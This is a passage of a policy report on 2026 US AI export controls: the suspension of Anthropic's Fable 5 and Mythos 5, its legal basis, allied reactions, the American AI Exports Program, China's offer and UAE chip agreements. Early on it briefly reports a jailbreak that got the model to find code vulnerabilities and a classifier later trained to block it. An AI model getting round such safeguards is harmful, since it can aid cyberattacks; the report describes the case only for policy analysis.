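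*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to repair or withdraw the model. Anthropic says that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It also denies that anyone genuinely asked for its cooperation first, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. But Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, which fits Sacks's version better.

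Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, all eight other models Anthropic tested could do so too. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom it showed the Amazon paper, also concluded that the controls were harming American cybersecurity. If they are right, the order denied a hostile intelligence service very little, because Kimi K2.7 was available throughout.

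The role of the government's own evaluators in the decision is unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center had tested both the old and new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong.

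Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked that dispute to the suspension. The administration denied any connection. It did not restrict OpenAI's existing models, although The Irish Times reported that they had shown comparable abilities. Whatever the motive, the practical effect on a customer in Lisbon or Nairobi was the same: they lost a service in a dispute between an American company and its government.

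*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports the terms Lutnick set in the letter that lifted the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Foreign users' governments were not party to any of these terms. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests, so foreign users got back a slightly more restrictive product.

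### A license requirement with no published rule

BIS usually restricts an item by publishing a rule, as it did for chips. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS had already used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Kessler told the committee that they do not need formal approval from the other departments that review ordinary license applications.

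The letter cited two legal powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of the second power odd because the order applied to people from every country.

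It is also doubtful that API access counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who queries Fable 5 receives its answers, not its weights or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. The 2025 control on model weights did not cover API users either.

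Commerce could reply that access eventually transfers the technology, because a user who collects enough answers can train a rival model on them (distillation). The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner a program's object code, the form that a machine runs, as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which particular answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. That theory would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards were too weak to block them, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

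In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. BIS avoided the question in its November rule on rented computing by licensing chip shipments. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, and the department withdrew it a week later.

In a letter to Lutnick, four members of the House, two from each party, had asked for the criteria behind the decision, whether other models had the same abilities, and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Foreign governments had the same questions and even less standing to ask them. A ministry that plans to buy chips can look up the TPP thresholds, but it had no equivalent for models. Kessler expects more rules on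 frontier models. In the meantime, he said, companies know that BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary review process that President Trump set up in a June 2 executive order.

### What users abroad lost

Most customers had used Fable 5 for only three days. One developer, in *The Government Just Told OpenAI to Slow GPT-5.6 Down*, describes learning of the shutdown from a notice in a live session that the software had fallen back to another model. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers found their tools disabled, but it names none of them, and few hospitals could have come to rely on a model in three days. Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*, quotes the head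 of Civo, a London company that sells an alternative to American clouds. He had a commercial reason to stress the damage to British firms, but he says only that they "may have experienced operational disruption".

Foreign users who lost access had good substitutes. Anthropic's customers could return to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier, and GPT-5.5 and open models were also available. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) concludes that Europe was not much worse off in the short run, because few tasks in its economy needed the very best model and few public agencies had built American models deeply into their work. The same order would do far more harm to a hospital that had been using a model for two years.

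Changing models still takes work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that could call the two models, including tools that automatically pick the newest version, and disable or reroute them. Before rerouting, a company also had to check that the substitute met its data handling rules, its promises to customers and any industry regulations.

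Cyber defenders lost more, because Mythos 5 had no close equivalent. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Financial Times that allies should have been using the models for defense just then. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that NATO lost access. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received Mythos at the start of June, but The Next Web also describes it as still in talks.

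### How allied governments responded

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office lobbied the White House over the weekend to exempt Britain, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated any relief would probably apply to the whole world, and it eventually did. Britain received no special treatment, even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

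The European Commission objected to the order's breadth. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (China Daily, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). The Commission had made the same argument against the chip caps in 2025. Virkkunen also raised the matter with the Trump administration, so the EU was negotiating with Washington over a commercial product.

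Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed nobody for the cutoff but said it would be a mistake not to diversify afterward, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He had launched a $2.3 billion national AI strategy eight days before the order. The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* notes that the strategy already treated reliance on foreign cloud companies as a weakness.

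Leaders of the G7, the group of large rich democracies that includes Japan, met in France that week. Some of their representatives and Lutnick discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. These partners could be countries or companies. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that the French president pursued the idea with Amodei and other technology executives. Washington had made no commitment by June 22, and the only trusted partners it approved on June 26 were American.

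Allied lobbying probably mattered less than pressure inside the United States. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter against the controls, and Anthropic could hardly develop its models while its foreign researchers were barred from them. AI Frontiers predicted that the ban would not last, partly because of those researchers. It recommends that European countries coordinate with Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, and build data centers that American AI companies need. Those companies are short of computing power, and Anthropic agreed in May to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month for capacity. An American company would still have to obey an order from Washington if its models ran in Europe, but the order would hurt the United States more.

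### Two earlier cutoffs by Microsoft

Foreign customers had lost American digital services before, though on a smaller scale. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although Indian law did not require it to. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. A country that relies on an American supplier can therefore be affected by other governments' sanctions as well.

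The second case concerns the International Criminal Court in The Hague. President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's Brad Smith replied that the company had never stopped serving the court. Microsoft acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, so the dispute is mainly about who disconnected him. The court later chose a German open-source package to replace Microsoft's office software.

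Sanctions name their targets, and an organization can often tell that it is at risk, whereas the June 2026 order named a product and covered all its foreign users. Nayara could also sue in India, because Microsoft does business there and is subject to Indian courts. The order against Anthropic bound an American company under American law, so Legion LegalTech had to challenge it in Washington.

### Access that another government can end

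Discussions of unequal access to AI usually concern the price of the service, the supply of computing power and the skills to use it. Schoemaker's *The Off-Switch Problem* adds revocability, the risk that a paying customer loses access because of a decision it had no say in. Funding does not solve this problem and can make it worse. If a donor pays for a country's clinics to use a foreign model, more clinics will depend on it, and a cutoff will do more damage.

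Schoemaker does not think every country should build its own model. A national model that locks in its users as tightly as the foreign one has only "changed the flag on it", he argues, and can be a drag on the economy for decades. He proposes that governments require interoperability, which would let customers move their applications and data to another provider without rebuilding them. Governments could write this requirement into procurement rules and competition law, and refuse to sign contracts without exit rights. Switching is often technically easy, since many providers accept requests in similar formats, but a hospital would still have to test the replacement on its own cases, preferably before it needed to switch.

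Exit rights are more useful than a promise of notice, because no contract could have made Anthropic keep the models running after the government's deadline. But switching helps only if the second supplier is not subject to the same order. In June, moving from Anthropic to OpenAI was enough, because the letter named only Anthropic. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), and the company limited it at first to a small group of partners. Nobody lost a service that time, but customers of both companies were waiting for decisions from the same government. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the voluntary review process that followed as de facto licensing.

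Schoemaker's remedy therefore includes regional and open-weight models alongside the American services. A hospital could use GPT-5.5 as its first fallback and keep a downloaded model, which no government can recall, as its second. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, although anyone using them through a Chinese company's API would still depend on a foreign government. For most office work, the lower quality would be tolerable. A power company searching its network for flaws before an attacker finds them has more reason to want the strongest model, and the fund does not expect Chinese models to match Mythos 5 soon.

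Interoperability also cannot make a company offer its best model abroad. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only and reportedly withheld it from the British institute that had tested Fable 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials saw the decision to withhold the model as part of a wider shift toward protectionism among American technology companies.

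## Packaged AI exports from the United States and China

In June 2026, the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration (ITA), which promotes US exports, was collecting proposals from companies for "full-stack" AI packages. These combine chips, cloud services, models and applications, and American diplomats can offer them to foreign governments. At the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick was cutting foreign customers off from Anthropic's models. China's offer to developing countries includes free models, cloud services and a new international organization, but very few chips.

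### From an executive order to 33 consortia

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to promote American AI packages and reduce other countries' reliance on technology from America's adversaries. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, points out that the adversary in question is China, whose open-weight models were becoming popular abroad. The department had until October 21 to start the program, but a week later it was still asking the public, in a Federal Register notice (2025), how consortia should form and which markets they should serve. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused.

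Companies could apply to the US AI export program from April 1 to June 30, 2026, and the International Trade Administration (2026) announced on July 6 that it had received 78 applications. David Fogel, a Commerce official, called this three times the expected number, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). GPPi cites a Politico report that former officials had expected far more. Both can be right, since Fogel's comparison implies an internal estimate of about 26, which was modest for a program open to the whole American technology industry.

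Commerce had planned to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, which meant about mid-September for the last applicants. It named the first 33 consortia on November 16, the same day BIS released its new chip rule. By then it had renamed the effort the American SI Exports Program. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) counts 19 lead companies for the 33 consortia, because several companies lead more than one. They include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. Armada (2026), a much smaller firm that builds portable data centers, announced that it also leads a consortium.

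### What a package contains

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires every consortium to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines (the tools that collect, clean and label data), models, security, and applications for a field such as health or farming. The biggest supplier in each layer, by value, must belong to the consortium. The lead company, or "anchor member", must be an American company with no foreign parent and have experience selling abroad.

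One company can cover several layers of an export package. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on Salesforce's cloud system, Hyperforce, with Informatica handling data governance. The customer's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, run through Salesforce's Agentforce platform using models from Salesforce or other companies.

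The US Commerce Department restricts where the parts of an American AI export package can come from. It presumes that the hardware qualifies if at least 51 percent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. That threshold could be hard to meet for packages built on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, but the department can still approve a package that falls short. Americans must normally own at least 51 percent of the company behind a model. Another country's open-weight model can also qualify if an American company deploys and supports it, but the department excludes Chinese ones.

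A foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models only as a "national champion" in its home country, and only if Commerce makes an exception. GPPi gives the example of Mistral, the French AI company, which could supply the models in a package for France but not in one for Senegal. Companies under Chinese control cannot take part even as subcontractors or local installers, so a government whose usual network contractor has a Chinese owner would need a different one for this work.

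The buyer does not have to take all five layers. Commerce calls the existing packages "pre-set" because they remain on offer to any interested country. On November 30 it opened an "on-demand" route for groups that form around a particular deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the customer wants.

### What the buyer gets and accepts

A selected consortium gets introductions to foreign officials, priority handling of its license applications, and referrals to US agencies that finance exports. The Commerce Department's *AI Consortia* page offers only priority in each case, and the call for proposals states that selection does not guarantee a license or a loan.

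Faster licensing does little for buyers in Germany or Kenya, where ordinary purchases need no license, or for American-owned data centers in the five countries on BIS's November list. It should help most when a local company in one of those five countries wants to own the chips, or when any company wants to install them in Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan.

Finance could matter more to poorer buyers. If the Export-Import Bank guarantees a loan, the US government repays the lender when the borrower cannot, which lowers the interest rate. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reported that the bank had more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity and a dedicated AI program, but had not disclosed how much it would lend or on what terms. *America's AI Exports Program*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the combined funds of the bank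 and the US International Development Finance Corporation at about $305 billion over six years. That money also has to cover the agencies' other projects, such as roads and power plants, and the bank's leaders have signaled that energy and minerals could take all of its remaining $100 billion. By comparison, American hyperscalers plan to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

The program's published rules bind the sellers, while the buyer's obligations come from the contract and any required export license. Qatar's recent agreement shows what Washington can ask of a buyer, although Commerce did not present it as part of the program. On November 23 the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, six times the number of H100s that the abandoned 2025 rule would have allowed a middle-tier country. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's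 national AI company, and up to 200,000, two-thirds of the total, are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance.

Buyers also risk losing part of a package later. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, who took the June suspension as a sign that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the program. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought it might be a one-off, but that companies would still have to plan for suddenly losing a layer. An order against one model company could stop a hospital's whole system if the applications in its package work only with that company's model.

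### Deals that industry would make anyway

The main complaint in Washington is that the program helps companies that don't need help. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration has handed its strategic decisions to industry and risks approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. GPPi also doubts that the program is much needed, because American AI companies' sales channels abroad already seem to work well.

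The November list partly supports the critics. Microsoft and IBM have sold to foreign governments for decades, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The requirement that anchors have international experience also favors established exporters. Armada's selection is some evidence against the critics' view.

In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht defends the general idea of export promotion and expects much of it to speed up good deals that have stalled because the buyer does not know what is available or lacks the staff to arrange a purchase. This is plausible for a small health ministry but less so for a Gulf investment fund. His argument would justify concentrating on countries with weak procurement offices, but the call for proposals lists no priority countries.

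Winter-Levy and Tawil want the administration to support only deals with a serious buyer, a contested location and a use that is likely to last. Officials would also check the seller's record and require protections against chip smuggling. In a few important cases, Commerce and the US Trade and Development Agency would turn a foreign partner's needs into a procurement memo, and American companies would submit competing bids. The partner would choose the winner, and the finance agencies would then support it.

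Competing bids would be better for buyers, because a government would choose a supplier for its own problem instead of picking a ready-made bundle. The on-demand route partly achieves this, since each application starts with a particular deal, but a consortium can apply without facing a rival. Winter-Levy and Tawil also acknowledge that the deals that most need government support are the most likely to have no sustainable business case, a problem that no redesign would remove.

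### Pax Silica and access to chips

Pax Silica is a separate State Department initiative that covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration with the United States in December 2025. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026, and Germany and the EU followed in June, according to GPPi. The signatories agree to reduce risky dependencies, coordinate investment and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is not legally binding and does not allocate chips.

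*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports new initiatives that officials announced in June. *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a State Department program from August to speed up trade in AI-related materials. Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, reports in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) that the United States and nine partners have also signed a San Francisco Declaration, with a proposed fund of $250 million. The fund would equal six days of Anthropic's payments to xAI for computing power.

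Membership has made no visible difference to who gets chips or models. Singapore was among the first to sign, yet in November BIS put it on the list of countries whose buyers need a license. Britain lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. Qatar signed in January but got its chip allocation through a separate agreement ten months later. German companies could buy chips without a license before Germany joined. Members may get a better hearing when they complain, but so far nothing they have signed entitles them to chips or models.

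### China's offer and what it has delivered

The Chinese government presents its offer as development policy. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at a conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, has 13 points. They include building data centers and computing capacity around the world, agreeing on common standards for computing power, sharing open-source technology and helping countries in the Global South obtain and use AI. The plan sets no budget, chip quantities or deadlines. It also has no equivalent of the American ban on Chinese suppliers.

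At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai. It had launched by August 2026, according to GPPi. Such a body can organize training and give poorer countries a say in technical standards, which Pax Silica does not offer most of them. It can do little about hardware, and Li himself mentioned the shortage of AI chips as an obstacle.

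Companies make the commercial offers for AI export packages. IFP thinks that China, despite its shortage of chips, could compete in countries with limited AI needs by bundling small numbers of chips with other technology infrastructure. Such a bundle could suit a ministry that wants to keep its data on site and needs only enough computing power to run a trained model.

There is little firm evidence that Huawei has delivered its Ascend AI chips abroad in large numbers. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend servers by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering small batches to customers in the Gulf and Thailand but had not closed any deals. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS had told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most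 200,000 AI chips that year, fewer than the 300,000 covered by Qatar's agreement alone, and that most or all would stay in China. Huawei's production has grown since but is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

Chinese cloud services are much easier to find. In the 2025 Oxford census, at least 17 of the 39 AI regions that Chinese companies ran were outside China. But many of these overseas regions probably use American accelerators, and their operators need a US license to buy more of the advanced ones. A customer that moves from Microsoft to Alibaba may therefore still depend on American chip policy.

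### Bargaining with two sellers

A second seller gives a government leverage if the first believes the government might buy from the second. Commerce says a proposal to the American program generally has a stronger case when the buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern, and when American involvement could change the decision. IFP recommends putting money into Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, where American and Chinese companies are competing, rather than the EU, where American companies are already strong. A loyal customer without a Chinese offer can therefore expect less help than an undecided one.

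How much leverage a buyer has depends on the layer. The costs of changing supplier below are rough judgments.

| Layer | American supply abroad | Chinese supply abroad | What changing supplier involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Plentiful, but some countries need a license | Very little | New machines and rewritten software |
| Cloud services | At least 61 AI regions outside the US | At least 17 AI regions outside China | Moving data and rebuilding systems, usually over months |
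| Models | The most capable ones, which Washington can suspend | Open-weight models, free to download | Tests and adjustments, often over days or weeks |
| Applications | Many, often tied to one company's platform | Chinese companies' own software, which can also run on American hardware | New software, data transfers and staff training, sometimes over years |

A government that threatens to fill a large data center with Huawei chips will probably not convince Washington, because Huawei could not deliver them. A threat to run public services on a Chinese open-weight model is believable, because the government could download one within hours. Governments can use that threat to seek lower prices, local hosting or better contract terms from American model companies, but they will find it harder to use it to get a larger chip allocation.

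The United States can also penalize buyers that use both American and Chinese technology. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export law, because the company had probably made them with American technology and without a license. The Emirati company G42 gave up Chinese equipment to secure its partnership with Microsoft. GPPi suggests that Washington could go further and make restricted chips available only to countries that buy American technology at every layer. The United States tried to keep Chinese suppliers out of 5G telephone networks in a similar way, with mixed results. A buyer is therefore safer using American and Chinese technology in separate projects than combining them in one building.

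### When one supplier provides every layer

A complete package is attractive to a government with few engineers. The parts should work together, one company is responsible when they don't, and the system may be running months earlier than one the government assembled itself. For a clinic network that has no AI, these benefits may justify some loss of independence.

The customer loses out later, when it wants to change suppliers. Suppose a ministry has used a package like Salesforce's for several years. Replacing the model might be simple, because the platform accepts models from other companies. Replacing the platform would mean moving the records, rebuilding every agent, reconnecting other government systems and retraining staff, all while the service keeps running. This difficulty gives the supplier leverage over the price of the next contract.

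Some supporters treat this as an advantage. IFP recommends US-operated cloud services over hardware sales partly for their "stickiness", because continuing subscriptions tie commercial success to long-term dependence on American infrastructure. It adds that the operator can check customers, keep records of use and revoke access. These features give Washington good reason to prefer cloud services, but they also give buyers good reason to think carefully before using them for a hospital or tax office. A Chinese company that ran the whole system would have the same hold over its customers, though the Chinese government has said less about this publicly.

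IFP proposes some protections for buyers. Packages could include data centers inside the country, tools for testing models independently, and confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data unreadable to the operator while a machine processes it. These measures protect privacy and help a government understand what it has bought, but they would not keep the service running if the supplier withdrew. To prepare for that, the ministry needs a tested fallback model and exit rights that cover its agent instructions as well as its data. It should arrange both before signing, while it can still choose the other seller.

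## The United Arab Emirates: buying chips by agreement with Washington

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a Gulf federation of about 11 million people, got access to American chips by negotiating directly with the US government. In early 2025 it faced a national cap and case-by-case licensing. By July 2026 its government and a short list of approved companies could import the most advanced chips without a license. In return it promised to invest heavily in the United States, cut its AI ties with China and let American companies run most of the hardware.

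### G42's break with Huawei

The main Emirati party is G42, an Abu Dhabi company with businesses in cloud computing, data centers, spacecraft and genomics. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so the company's promises are close to being the state's. According to *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* (Hawkins, Bloomberg, November 2025), G42 told American lawmakers around 2024 that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and divest from Chinese companies, and it promised to divest from Huawei. That cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 that year. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

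The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which is a contract between private firms despite its name. Microsoft says the agreement binds both to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and "know your customer" checks, which identify who is renting the machines. Both governments helped shape it, and Microsoft took comments from members of Congress from both parties.

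Microsoft then became one of the few companies with US licenses to ship AI chips to the UAE. Under the Biden administration it accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there. The A100 is a 2020 chip with a TPP of about 5,000. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed Microsoft to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, using the much newer GB300. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the country from 2023 to 2029, over $10 billion of it on data centers.

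### The agreement of May 2025

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the national caps. He and the Emirati president unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, which at full capacity would use roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest AI campus outside the United States. G42 would build it on 10 square miles, American companies would help operate it, and nuclear, solar and gas plants would power it. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the site, close enough for fast service. The agreement reserved the computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

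The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that costs about $30 billion. G42's partners in it include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

Neither government announced how many chips the UAE could buy, and the reported figure of 500,000 a year comes from anonymous sources. Malay Mail (2025), carrying a Reuters report, described a draft under which G42 would get 20 percent, or 100,000 chips a year, and American companies would share the rest. The arrangement would last at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), based on Bloomberg's reporting, gave the same split and estimated that G42 could end up with the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s. At the reported rate, the UAE would receive 1.5 million chips over three years, including 300,000 for G42.

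The UAE got more from the negotiations than American officials had first intended. According to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), the plan before Trump's trip was at one point to approve about 100,000 chips a year. Some officials thought that the United States got too little in return for the increase, particularly on China, and that the security conditions were too vague.

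The UAE mostly offered money in return. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit cites a commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The UAE also agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. It is hard to know how much of this is new, because the UAE had made the $1.4 trillion pledge in March, before the chip agreement, and its investment funds already held large American assets. Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual economic output.

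### How many chips the Emirati firm controls

The first licenses after the agreement did not include G42. *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* (Tom's Hardware, October 2025) reported that American companies with data centers in the country would operate all the chips. G42 got its own approval on November 19, for up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, credited the approval to sustained talks between the two governments in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*.

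A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, almost four times that of an H100. G42's license therefore covered the equivalent of roughly 130,000 H100s, more than twice the abandoned cap for the whole country. But the 35,000 chips it licensed were only about a third of the 100,000 that G42 was reportedly due each year.

| | Emirati firms | American companies in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reported draft, May 2025 | 100,000 chips a year, all for G42 | 400,000 chips a year |
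| Published license amounts, end of 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | Microsoft: 81,900 A100 equivalents, or about 6,800 GB300s by TPP |
| Rule of July 2026 | No license and no stated limit for G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027 | No license and no stated limit for eight named companies |

G42's published license figures were higher than Microsoft's, but they do not necessarily contradict the one-fifth share, because Oracle and other American companies have not published their amounts and a license sets only the maximum that can be delivered. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, expected American cloud companies to own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE. No public count shows how many chips either side has installed.

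Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. If G42 buys chips for Stargate UAE and OpenAI rents them, an American company is using Emirati-owned chips. For an Emirati ministry or university, the most important figure is how much of its share G42 keeps for local customers, which the company has not published.

### License-free, with conditions

BIS went much further on July 10, 2026. The rule in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moved the UAE out of the country groups for weapons concerns and into Country Group A:5, alongside close American allies. According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), the UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export control regimes, the agreements through which supplier countries coordinate their controls.

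Even with the UAE in the group, anyone there still needs a license to import chips unless BIS has put them on an approved list. The list covers Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It leaves out state-owned corporations and government contractors, so the national oil company would need a license for its own cluster. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), every end user must be on the list, not only the purchaser. G42 therefore cannot import servers license-free and sell them on to a local bank.

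Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS also promised to favorably review license applications involving MGX, an Emirati AI investment company.

G42 and Core42 are on the list only until April 6, 2027. To stay on it after that, they must either apply again or "become U.S. companies," a phrase the rule does not define. In July, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. G42, the UAE's national AI company, may therefore have to become partly or wholly American to keep its easy access to chips.

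All these arrangements restrict Chinese customers. The two governments agreed in May 2025 to strengthen customer checks at the campus. The license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad also applies in the UAE, as the legal publisher Mondaq explains. So does BIS's November 2026 control on data centers with large Chinese customers, whose threshold equals only 200 GB300s.

Outsiders cannot judge how strict the remaining conditions are, because neither government has published them. The November 2025 licenses required G42 to meet security and reporting standards, but Bloomberg's sources would not describe them. Microsoft's Smith called the conditions on his company's licenses "very strict". The White House said the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. BIS keeps an export control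 officer in the country to help monitor trade in sensitive goods.

Under the license-free list, officials no longer review each shipment to G42 before it leaves. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that this ends the debate inside the administration over the company's possible Chinese customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, attacked the rule because, she said, the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's defense and trade ties with the United States, its investments there, and its help in the war against Iran.

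### What is running, and what the war changed

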